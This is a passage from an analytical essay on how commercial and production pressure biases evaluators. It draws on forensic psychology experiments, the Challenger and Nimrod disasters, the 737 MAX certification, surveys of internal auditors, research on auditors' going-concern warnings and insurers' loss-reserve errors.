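Disclosure thus works best when a listener can show that the adviser lied. This is rarely possible with an estimate of a rare failure, because a biased figure can fall well within the defensible range. Disclosure can also pressure the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people felt obliged to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private.

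### Telling unnoticed bias from deliberate shading

The Murrie experiment shows that working for one side changes experts' scores, but it doesn't show that the experts were unaware of it. The supposed lawyers hinted at future paid work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, so the experts had a reason to please them. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, raises the possibility that some knowingly skewed their scores to suit the side that hired them. The effect was weaker on the mechanical instrument, but that doesn't show whether the bias was honest, since less discretion limits both honest bias and lying.

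Murrie and colleagues claim an allegiance effect only "among some forensic experts", and a three-point average gap could come from small shifts by many people or large ones by a few. In a later experiment, Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on children's testimony to review a police interview for one side or the other. The experts favoured their own side in the points they planned to stress in court when the interview was fairly sound, but not when the police had asked very leading questions. Which side hired them did not significantly change their ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality in either case. These results appear in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, whose title reverses the finding.

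After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini showed their experts how their scores compared with other people's. The experts still thought the problem was with others. Those in public employment suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. People unaware of their own bias would say this, but so would experts who slanted their scores deliberately. Neal and Grisso (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Bias in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, consider unnoticed bias the bigger challenge, partly because colleagues are likely to recognise an expert who slants deliberately. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the deliberately biased experts whom colleagues fail to recognise.

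To test whether experts shade their scores deliberately or lean without noticing, an experiment could ask each expert for a second, private score and pay a large bonus if it matched an independent panel's. If the private scores were much closer to the panel's than the original scores were, that would point to deliberate shading. A partial improvement would be hard to interpret, because the bonus might also make honest experts more careful.

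Researchers could also vary when the experts learn who has hired them. Half would find out before reading the file, and half after reading it and taking notes but before scoring. Both groups would have the same reason to please the client, but the second would have read the evidence without a side to favour. If bias enters through selective reading, the second group should lean less towards the client. Deliberate shading should be about the same in both groups.

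Whether evaluators lean deliberately or without noticing affects which remedies are worth trying. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to forget about better training and stronger sanctions and to eliminate conflicts of interest instead. This advice goes further than the laboratory evidence. A $3 bonus did not remove the bias, but none of the experiments tested whether the prospect of losing a licence would make auditors check their judgement more carefully. The field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat is a stronger test, because it changed how working auditors got their jobs and pay.

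## The view that organisations come to accept more risk under production pressure

Sociologists and safety engineers have proposed that schedule and budget pressure gradually raises the level of risk an organisation treats as acceptable. This can happen even when every evaluator is honest and unbiased and every measurement is accurate, because the results are compared with a looser limit.

Suppose the heater company's own rule is to fix any design with more than 5 faults per 1,000, which is half the legal limit. One design measures 6, and fixing it would mean missing the winter season. The engineers study the fault, decide that it is rarely dangerous and let the company sell the heater, and nobody gets hurt. The next design measures 7, and the company sells it too because it is only slightly worse than one that sold safely. A few years later the company sells designs at 9 without fixing them,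 even though every evaluator has reported the right figure and nobody has proposed raising the limit from 5 to 9.

### How the limit moves

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety scientist Rasmussen described an organisation as moving within three boundaries (summarised in the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*). The organisation runs out of money if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to stay clear of the financial boundary, and staff look for easier ways to work. Both tend to push the organisation towards accidents. Losses and overwork are easy to notice, but people may learn where the safety boundary lies only by crossing it. Rasmussen wrote in the caption to his diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries*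 (2021), that under strong pressures of this kind "behaviour will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance."

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described in detail how this process worked at NASA, the US space agency, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she expected to find managers breaking rules. After years of studying NASA's documents and interviews, she concluded that the cause was mistake rather than misconduct. She called the process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people inside an organisation come to see as normal what outsiders would see as a departure from safe practice.

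Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against the burning gas inside. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. In February 1984 it damaged two more. Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA kept flying. The original standard had allowed no damage, and the new one left a margin of 0.005 inches. In 1985 gas got past a main ring and damaged the backup behind it. NASA's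 Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

Vaughan found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. After a successful flight, that decision became a precedent. Some flights came back undamaged, which suggested that the latest fix had worked, and when damage became frequent, it came to seem routine. Money also affected what people worried about. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive to lose, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings."

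Reviews did not stop the process, because each higher level of management saw less of the evidence. Engineers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the case was two pages long and took ten minutes. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that the organisation's structure keeps leaders from seeing a problem without anyone deciding to conceal it.

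The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers also relied on tests and calculations. But the run of successful flights added little to that evidence. Even with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight, there would be about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without one.

### The night before the launch

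The forecast temperature for the Challenger launch was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had got past the main seals on that flight. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly. In a telephone conference the evening before the launch, they recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how Thiokol's recommendation changed. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice to delay but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, replied that the colder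 flight had far more soot, but he could not quantify the danger. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching.

Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he did not realise until several days later that the roles had switched.

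The switch in the burden of proof matters because often neither side can meet it. Suppose the cold gave the joint a 20% chance of failing. The engineers couldn't prove that it would fail, and the managers couldn't prove that it was safe. With the same evidence and the same honest estimate of the risk, the launch would go ahead if the engineers had to prove the danger, but not if the managers had to prove safety.

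The engineers had a better case than they managed to make. The commission's table covers 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Hot gas had left traces on a ring between booster segments on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the nineteen warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected only about once in 250 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cut-off was chosen after the fact. A change to a leak test could also explain the pattern, since all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test's air pressure, which may have blown holes in the putty protecting the rings. But among the fifteen flights with the higher pressure, the probability is still only about one in 90. The flight data could not have given Boisjoly a failure rate for 26°F, which was far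 below any temperature in the record.

### Did managers suppress a warning?

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that managers at the booster contractor, Thiokol, reversed their position and recommended launching "to accommodate a major customer." They did so at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and against the views of their own engineers. The commission also found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's objections or the six earlier waivers of a launch constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, replied that the matter was for his level to decide because the launch broke no existing rule.

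Vaughan argues that the commission misread ordinary NASA practice. A waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review, so granting one meant following the rules. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared on charts for parts throughout the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted the damage. She also found that, of the fifteen working engineers in the telephone conference, the commission called only the seven who opposed the launch.

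Her account is convincing about much of the period before the final night. Even Boisjoly testified that laboratory results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly. But in a 1979 memo, Marshall engineers had called Thiokol's position on the joint design "completely unacceptable". In 1983 NASA waived its requirement for a reliable backup seal. According to the commission, interviews with two officials indicated that NASA did this so that the next shuttle could fly, though the official who signed the waiver denied it. Compliance with rules is also a weak defence when managers can classify a problem so that the rules don't apply. Marshall did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the damage never entered the system that would have reported it to senior officials flight by flight.

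The final night fits the view less well. Everyone on the call heard that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and Thiokol had reason to please its customer. Lund's testimony suggests that even then some managers did not notice how far their standard had moved. But Boisjoly had noticed the danger and said so. He objected, "You make us sound like puppets," when he read Vaughan's draft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

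NASA had its own staff to question a contractor's engineers. In US aircraft certification, the manufacturer's employees do some of the checking on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain Boeing employees to confirm that the company's designs meet federal requirements.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. Engineers judge the danger of such a fault partly by how fast they expect pilots to counter it. Federal guidelines assumed four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator, as Business Jet Traveler reported from the congressional investigation. The investigators condemned Boeing for withholding this result, though they accepted that no rule required the company to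 share it. Boeing officials also told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals need not mention MCAS, according to a letter by the committee chairs, DeFazio and Larsen. The officials claimed that MCAS worked only far outside normal flying conditions, but it activated within them on both flights.

The investigation documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information, according to AirInsight. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", a finding quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

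Employees had reported pressure before the crashes. DeFazio and Larsen write that 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey in November 2016 perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure how many employees changed a finding because of pressure. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, a supervisor on the 737 assembly line warned senior managers about schedule pressure and safety. The FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on members of the Boeing unit that does work delegated by the FAA, according to Claims Journal (2020). Such letters open an inquiry and do not establish wrongdoing.

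The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a chapter on production pressure, but the majority party's staff wrote the report, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution. The case is also poor evidence for slow drift. Vaughan could follow one kind of damage through years of flights and see NASA accept more of it, whereas the MCAS evidence mostly concerns the development of a single aircraft. A company that keeps an unwelcome test result from its regulator also looks more like the incentive model's knowing evaluator. The MAX case does show that pressure can reach people who formally work for the regulator.

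### The Nimrod safety case

Long service without a disaster can also bias an evaluation before it begins. The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, had been in service for over 30 years when one caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared it with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence firm QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

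*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. But most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for three decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. Proper care would have revealed the fire risks from a hot-air duct and from the modification for air-to-air refuelling, according to passages reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

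The assumption had some basis, since 30 years of flying is evidence against common faults, but it is much weaker evidence against a rare fire. The evaluators were supposed to find out whether the aircraft was safe, but they began by assuming it was. Haddon-Cave also described cynicism and incompetence, so an innocent shift in standards cannot explain everything. In a 2017 speech, he criticised safety cases with "prior assumptions of safety" and recalled his proposal to rename them "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name was among the four it rejected (UK Military Aviation Authority, 2014).

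### Internal auditors under pressure

Internal auditors check a firm's controls and risks from inside it. Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, and Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, studied them for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. They surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America and interviewed some of them, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The survey asked about direct instructions. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the results:

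| Instruction received | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Omit or modify an important audit finding, at least once | 54.7% |
| Do no audit work in a high-risk area | 49.0% |
| Work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone | 31.5% |

Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure*, written for the same institute, analyses a larger survey of more than 14,500 people from 166 countries. The survey asked whether anyone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a finding or report that they believed to be valid. As CFO reports, 23% said yes and 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg added the two to get a "pressure score" of 34%, which treats every refusal as a yes. Among those who answered, 26% said yes. The lower figure is consistent with the North American one, because the questions were worded differently and heads of audit deal with executives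 more often than their staff do.

Neither figure measures how often risks went unreported. An auditor who received such an instruction once in a long career counts the same as one who received it every month. Some auditors will also have refused. People who had a bad experience may have been more likely to answer the survey.

These instructions fit the incentive model better than the normalisation of deviance, because an executive who orders an auditor to drop a finding knows about it. Keeping auditors out of high-risk areas, by contrast, prevents them from making the finding, so senior managers may later believe in good faith that there is no problem.

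### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Investigators who know that a disaster happened look for the decisions that led to it, and in any large organisation they will find some that look bad. Suppose 80 of 100 chemical plants loosen a safety limit over ten years. Five plants have a serious accident, and four of those had loosened the limit. Investigators who look only at the accidents will find this drift in 80% of them. But 76 of the 95 plants without an accident, also 80%, had loosened the limit, so in this example the plants that drifted were no more likely to have an accident than the plants that did not.

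The Challenger, MAX and Nimrod investigations all began with a disaster, so they could not compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not. For a fair test, researchers would record every exception and relaxed limit at many organisations with similar hazards, before anyone knew the outcome. They would then check whether organisations under more production pressure relaxed their limits more, and whether those that relaxed them more had more accidents. Because accidents are rare, the study would have to be large or count near misses as well. The same records would help to separate drift from deliberate shading, since loosening limits after each success suggests drift and loosening them just before a deadline suggests that someone wanted a particular answer. Researchers could apply this test to NASA's waivers or to AI developers' changes to their safety frameworks.

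The auditor surveys, which did not select firms that had suffered disasters, suggest that pressure on evaluators is far more common than catastrophe. NASA's records show that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same top category of danger as the booster joints, and that the agency routinely flew with known flaws it had classified as acceptable. Under the same pressures, NASA also often delayed launches. Vaughan notes that it had delayed Challenger's last launch three times and the preceding shuttle launch seven times, and that the booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay. Based on these partial comparisons, production pressure and accepted flaws are poor predictors of an accident by themselves.

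*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift towards danger. This shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but the simulation includes the pressures he proposed, so it cannot show that real firms behave this way.

Vaughan did make one forecast. In her 1996 book on Challenger, she argued that replacing NASA's managers would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same pressures, and she warned that cost and production had again become priorities. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and Vaughan attributes the loss to the same organisational causes. The forecast is evidence for her explanation, but it gave no date or probability, and the shuttle was dangerous enough that a second loss was likely even if her explanation was wrong.

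## The view that reputation, liability and expertise keep the distortion small

Many accounting researchers accept that evaluators face commercial pressure but doubt that it often changes their results. An auditor who approves false accounts may keep one client but lose many others, and investors may sue. Auditors also know things about a company that their critics don't, so a figure that looks lenient to outsiders may be right.

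### Why one client may not be worth the risk

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest than small ones. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain her reasoning. A new auditor must spend time learning how a client's business works. Audit firms compete for the client by charging too little in the first year and expect to make the money back later. Each existing client is therefore a source of future profits, which the client can threaten to take away. But a false report for one client puts the profits from all the others at risk.

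Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profits, and one of them will leave unless the auditor approves a false figure. There is a 10% chance that the truth comes out, in which case half of the other clients leave. An auditor with 100 clients then expects to lose 10% of half of $99 million, or about $5 million, so it should let the client go. An auditor with 5 clients expects to lose only $200,000 and gains by giving in. With n equal clients, a probability q of exposure and a share s of the other clients leaving after it, refusing pays when

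qs(n − 1) > 1

In this example, that requires more than 21 clients. The argument is weaker when clients are large. If the client making the threat is worth $10 million, even an auditor with 99 other clients gains by giving in. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, therefore treats a diversified fee income as the main private incentive for good audits.

Simunic and Stein point out that nobody had yet demonstrated the learning costs on which the argument depends. DeAngelo also defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Fear of losing clients is a good reason to report a problem, but Simunic and Stein think the link between that fear and discovering a problem is vague.

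The argument also holds only if clients value accuracy. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked 17 members of audit committees, which oversee companies' audits, to choose between two audit teams in 12 comparisons each. The accuracy of a team's past opinions explained more of the members' choices than most other signs of quality, such as the partner's experience. But the choices were hypothetical, and real committees often can't tell how accurate a team has been.

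### Liability and inside knowledge

Liability gives auditors another reason to refuse a client, but it can also make them exaggerate risk. The clearest example is the *going-concern warning*, a statement in the audit report that there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year. Investors may sue an auditor who gave no warning before a company failed, but an auditor may lose the client by giving one, since companies that receive warnings change auditors more often.

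Suppose a missed failure would cost the auditor $10 million in damages, and a needless warning would cost it $500,000 in lost fees. The auditor then gains by warning whenever the chance of failure is above about 5%, which few people would call substantial doubt. If the damages were also $500,000, it would gain by warning only when the chance was above 50%. The same evidence can therefore lead an auditor to overstate or understate the risk, depending on the damages courts award.

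Professional standards limit this freedom. The US standard told auditors to look for signs of trouble, such as repeated losses, and then to consider managers' plans to sell assets or raise money. An auditor that has seen a bank's agreement to lend may be right to give no warning, although an outsider who sees only the losses will think the auditor lenient. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, could not see such plans and had to infer them from the following year's accounts. But inside knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who sign the report, and at NASA much of it never reached the officials who approved the launch.

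### Whether higher fees buy silence

If auditors withhold warnings in return for fees, companies that pay more should receive fewer warnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested this on 1,158 financially distressed US companies. They found no significant link between warnings and what companies paid their auditors, whether for audits, for other services such as consulting, or in total. They say this is consistent with auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighing the gains from pleasing a client.

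*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no link between non-audit fees and warnings, this time among manufacturers. Companies with higher audit fees received more warnings, perhaps because troubled companies take more work to audit.

Reynolds and Francis studied auditors' local offices, where one client can matter far more than it does to the whole firm. Some offices of the largest firms had only one listed client, and losing a large client could mean redundancies and lower pay for partners. Among 2,439 US companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that mattered more to their auditor's office were somewhat more likely to receive a warning (p = 0.06). Reynolds and Francis conclude that auditors were protecting their reputations.

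Their measure of a client's importance makes this conclusion doubtful. They used the logarithm of sales, so a company with $10 billion in sales counts for less than twice as much as one with $10 million, although its audit fee would be many times larger. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many listed clients an office has. The result may only mean that offices with few clients give more warnings.

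In *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, Hope and Langli (2007) studied private companies in Norway, where auditors risked little by being lenient. Private companies matter less to an auditor's reputation than listed ones, and Norwegian courts heard only 40 cases against auditors between 1945 and 2005, 12 of which concerned annual accounts and audit reports. In samples of 17,390 to 433,176 company-years, they found no evidence that companies paying higher fees were less likely to receive warnings or other critical opinions.

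The Norwegian finding supports the claim that fees distort audits little, but it weakens the usual explanation. If fear of lawsuits and lost clients keeps US auditors honest, Norwegian auditors should have been more lenient towards the companies that paid them most, and they were not. Hope and Langli suggest that professional ethics also matter.

### What comparisons of fees can miss

All these studies compare clients who pay more with clients who pay less, so they cannot detect a bias that favours all paying clients equally. Reynolds and Francis acknowledge that their design assumes auditors report objectively on smaller clients. The psychologists' view predicts a bias towards all clients, since in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman even agents on a flat fee favoured their own side. The fee studies are therefore better evidence against deliberate distortion that grows with the reward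 than against unnoticed bias.

*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the further possibility that going-concern warnings are too weak a measure to reveal bias. An auditor can approve flattering accounts for a healthy company, where nobody would expect a warning. Research on other measures is also mixed. Hope and Langli cite a US study that linked non-audit services to signs of manipulated earnings, but a later analysis found that the link disappeared after controlling for companies' performance.

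Some studies, including two small ones in Australia and the UK, have found fewer warnings where fees were higher. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian companies with higher non-audit fees received fewer but more accurate warnings. One innocent explanation is that an auditor who has also consulted for a company may know it better and so give fewer false alarms.

*Contagious Deregulation* offers stronger evidence of leniency because it uses a change in the rules rather than differences between clients. A reform relaxed the rules for smaller grants, which reduced the demand for audits. The affected auditors lost an average of 1.6 to 1.9 clients. They then gave fewer negative reports on larger grants, which the reform had not deregulated, apparently to keep their remaining clients. Before the reform, their results had followed the same trend as those of other auditors.

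### What inspectors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of companies' auditors, re-examines some audits each year. It calls an audit deficient in the most serious category if the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The four largest firms, known as the Big Four, have much lower rates than the next two, as Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report:

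| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The gap fits DeAngelo's prediction that larger firms do better audits, but larger firms can also spend more on training and software. The rates don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose riskier ones. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the profession, counted only one restatement, a correction of published accounts, among the 312 audits behind the 2025 figures.

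George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the figures suggest. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that their combined rate would have fallen from 20% to between 14% and 17% if earlier trends had continued. Instead it fell to 8%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer suspects that the board removed some of them.

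He admits that this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and rates were already falling in 2024. But the inspectors are evaluators too, and outsiders can't tell whether audits got better or inspections got softer. An independent team could find out by re-inspecting a sample of audits from both years to the same standard.

Results are worse for auditors of brokerage firms. The PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality* treats these audits as a case where auditors have less to fear from lawsuits and damage to their reputation. These weaker incentives may explain the high rate, but brokerages also use different auditors and pose different problems, so the comparison with listed companies is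 rough.

Published inspections can make reputation matter more. The smallest audit firms typically lose their clients after a bad report, according to research by Brian Daugherty described in Compliance Week. The clients tend to move to other small firms that have no published faults yet.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though, by DeAngelo's argument, it should have been hard to corrupt. It was one of the five largest audit firms in the world, and no single client was worth risking the whole business.

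Andersen's punishment was severe, but researchers disagree about how much of it came from lost reputation. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied the three days after Andersen admitted shredding a significant number of documents. Andersen's clients other than Enron lost about 2% of their market value, and clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002). Chaney and Philipich think investors had lost confidence in Andersen's audits.

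Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, offer another explanation for the larger losses among Andersen's clients, including those in Houston. Oil prices fell sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in different industries from its rivals' clients.

Prosecutors indicted Andersen on 14 March 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. This is unclear evidence about reputation, because a criminal conviction threatened Andersen's right to audit listed companies, which gave even clients who trusted its work a reason to leave.

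Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, argued after the scandal that the value of a law-abiding reputation prevents fraud better than tighter regulation, the University of Washington reported. He based this on how white-collar crime affects companies' share prices, which shows what firms lose once people know about the crime. Andersen had a great deal to lose and still failed. One failure among thousands of audits doesn't refute Karpoff, since nobody can count the frauds that fear of ruin prevented, but it shows that this fear is not always enough.

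### When reputation can work

Reputation can discipline an evaluator only if people discover the false report soon, trace it to the evaluator, and penalise the person responsible. The auditor with 100 clients expected to lose about $5 million by giving in and $1 million by refusing. If the chance of discovery falls from 10% to 1%, the expected loss from giving in falls to about $500,000, which is less than the loss from refusing. Giving in also costs less than refusing if discovery takes 20 years and the auditor discounts future losses by 10% a year, because the $5 million expected loss is then worth only about $740,000 today.

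Even when an audit firm would lose by giving in to a client, the partner in charge may gain. If 50 partners equally share an expected loss of $5 million, each expects to lose $100,000. A partner who would lose $200,000 in pay if the client left is financially better off approving the false figure. Andersen's collapse hurt many employees who had nothing to do with Enron, while some former clients followed their Andersen audit teams to new firms. Francis, who had studied audit offices with Reynolds, later concluded that individual partners and teams mattered more to audit quality than he had believed. Firms can reduce the conflict by making partners' pay depend on later checks of their work.

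A failure is hard to blame on the auditor because an honest auditor can also miss a problem. In a model that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) describes, investors therefore judge an auditor's integrity from all its reports, and one bad report lowers the share prices of the auditor's other clients. This check works only if investors can eventually tell which reports were bad.

Going-concern warnings meet these conditions unusually well. A bankruptcy is public and either happens within the year or doesn't, and the audit firm's name is on the report. Most of the evidence that fees don't corrupt auditors comes from these warnings, so it concerns a judgement that is easy to check.

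Estimates of rare harms are much harder to check. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an explosion at a chemical plant at 1 in 10,000 a year, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The plant still has a 98% chance of going 20 years without an explosion, and even an explosion would not prove the estimate wrong. Delayed harms, such as an illness that appears decades after exposure to a chemical, may come to light after the evaluator has retired and the firm has closed. Liability still gives evaluators some reason for caution, but it falls far more on missed dangers than on false alarms. An engineer who put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100 would have even less to fear, because people would credit the precautions for 20 years without an explosion.

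## Which way the error goes: evidence from insurers' reserves and claims

An insurer's estimate of what its claims will cost is much easier to check than an engineer's estimate of the risk of a rare explosion. A company that insures thousands of drivers pays for accidents every year, and most of the bills arrive within a few years. US insurers also have to report how their estimates change as the bills come in. Researchers can therefore see whether an insurer's first estimate was too high or too low, and compare the error with what its managers stood to gain.

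### How researchers check a reserve

A *loss reserve* is an insurer's estimate of what it still has to pay for losses that have already happened, including losses not yet reported. It is usually the largest liability on the insurer's balance sheet, as Eastman (2017) notes in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*. The insurer's actuaries, who specialise in estimating future claims, generally recommend a range of acceptable figures, and managers choose one. Managers therefore have discretion even if the actuaries are impartial.

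Insurers count expected claims as a cost. An extra $10 million in reserves lowers this year's pre-tax profit by $10 million. If the insurer turns out not to need the money, it releases the reserve and a later year's profit rises by the same amount.

At the end of 2006, Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company estimated that the year's losses would cost it $7,073.9 million. Five years later, it put the same losses at $6,919.3 million. The *reserve error* is the first estimate minus the revised one, so a positive error means the first estimate was too high. Nationwide's error was $154.7 million, or about 2.2% of its first estimate. Researchers usually add up the errors for all the years still open at a given date. For all losses incurred by the end of 2006, Nationwide's error was $170.5 million, or about 0.5% of its first estimate of those losses.

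A total can hide errors in opposite directions. Eastman reproduces a filing by another insurer, ACE American, which overestimated its total losses up to the end of 2006 by $1.34 billion but underestimated those from before 2002 by about $330 million.

Errors like these can be honest mistakes. The revised estimate also comes from the insurer, which may still be delaying the reporting of losses on claims that take decades to settle. Researchers therefore test whether errors across many insurers vary with the insurers' incentives.

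### Why a capped bonus can lead to overstatement

Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1% of any profit above $50 million, up to a maximum of $500,000. The bonus stops growing once profit reaches $100 million.

| Profit with an accurate reserve | Bonus with an accurate reserve | Bonus if the reserve is $20 million too high | Bonus if the reserve is $20 million too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
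| $80 million | $300,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $120 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

In a very good or very bad year, over-reserving by $20 million does not reduce the manager's bonus. It also adds $20 million to a later year's profit, which could raise that year's bonus by up to $200,000. In the middling year, under-reserving earns the manager $200,000 at once. Under the general incentive model, the error should go in whichever direction is rewarded, and this contract rewards opposite errors in different years.

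In *Insurer Reserve Error and Executive Compensation*, Eckles and Halek (2010) found that managers who received no bonus, or whose bonus had probably reached its cap, tended to over-reserve. Managers whose bonus was probably still below the cap tended to under-reserve. Eckles and Halek had to infer from each company's performance which managers were at the cap.

Honest error could explain part of this pattern, but not the result at the cap. An estimate that happens to be too high lowers profit and may lose the manager the bonus, so managers without bonuses would tend to have over-reserved anyway. An estimate that happens to be too low could likewise lift profit into the range that earns a bonus. But if the errors were honest, the most profitable companies should, if anything, have under-reserved, because under-reserving raises reported profit. Eckles and Halek found that these companies over-reserved,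 so the result at the cap is the most persuasive part of their evidence.

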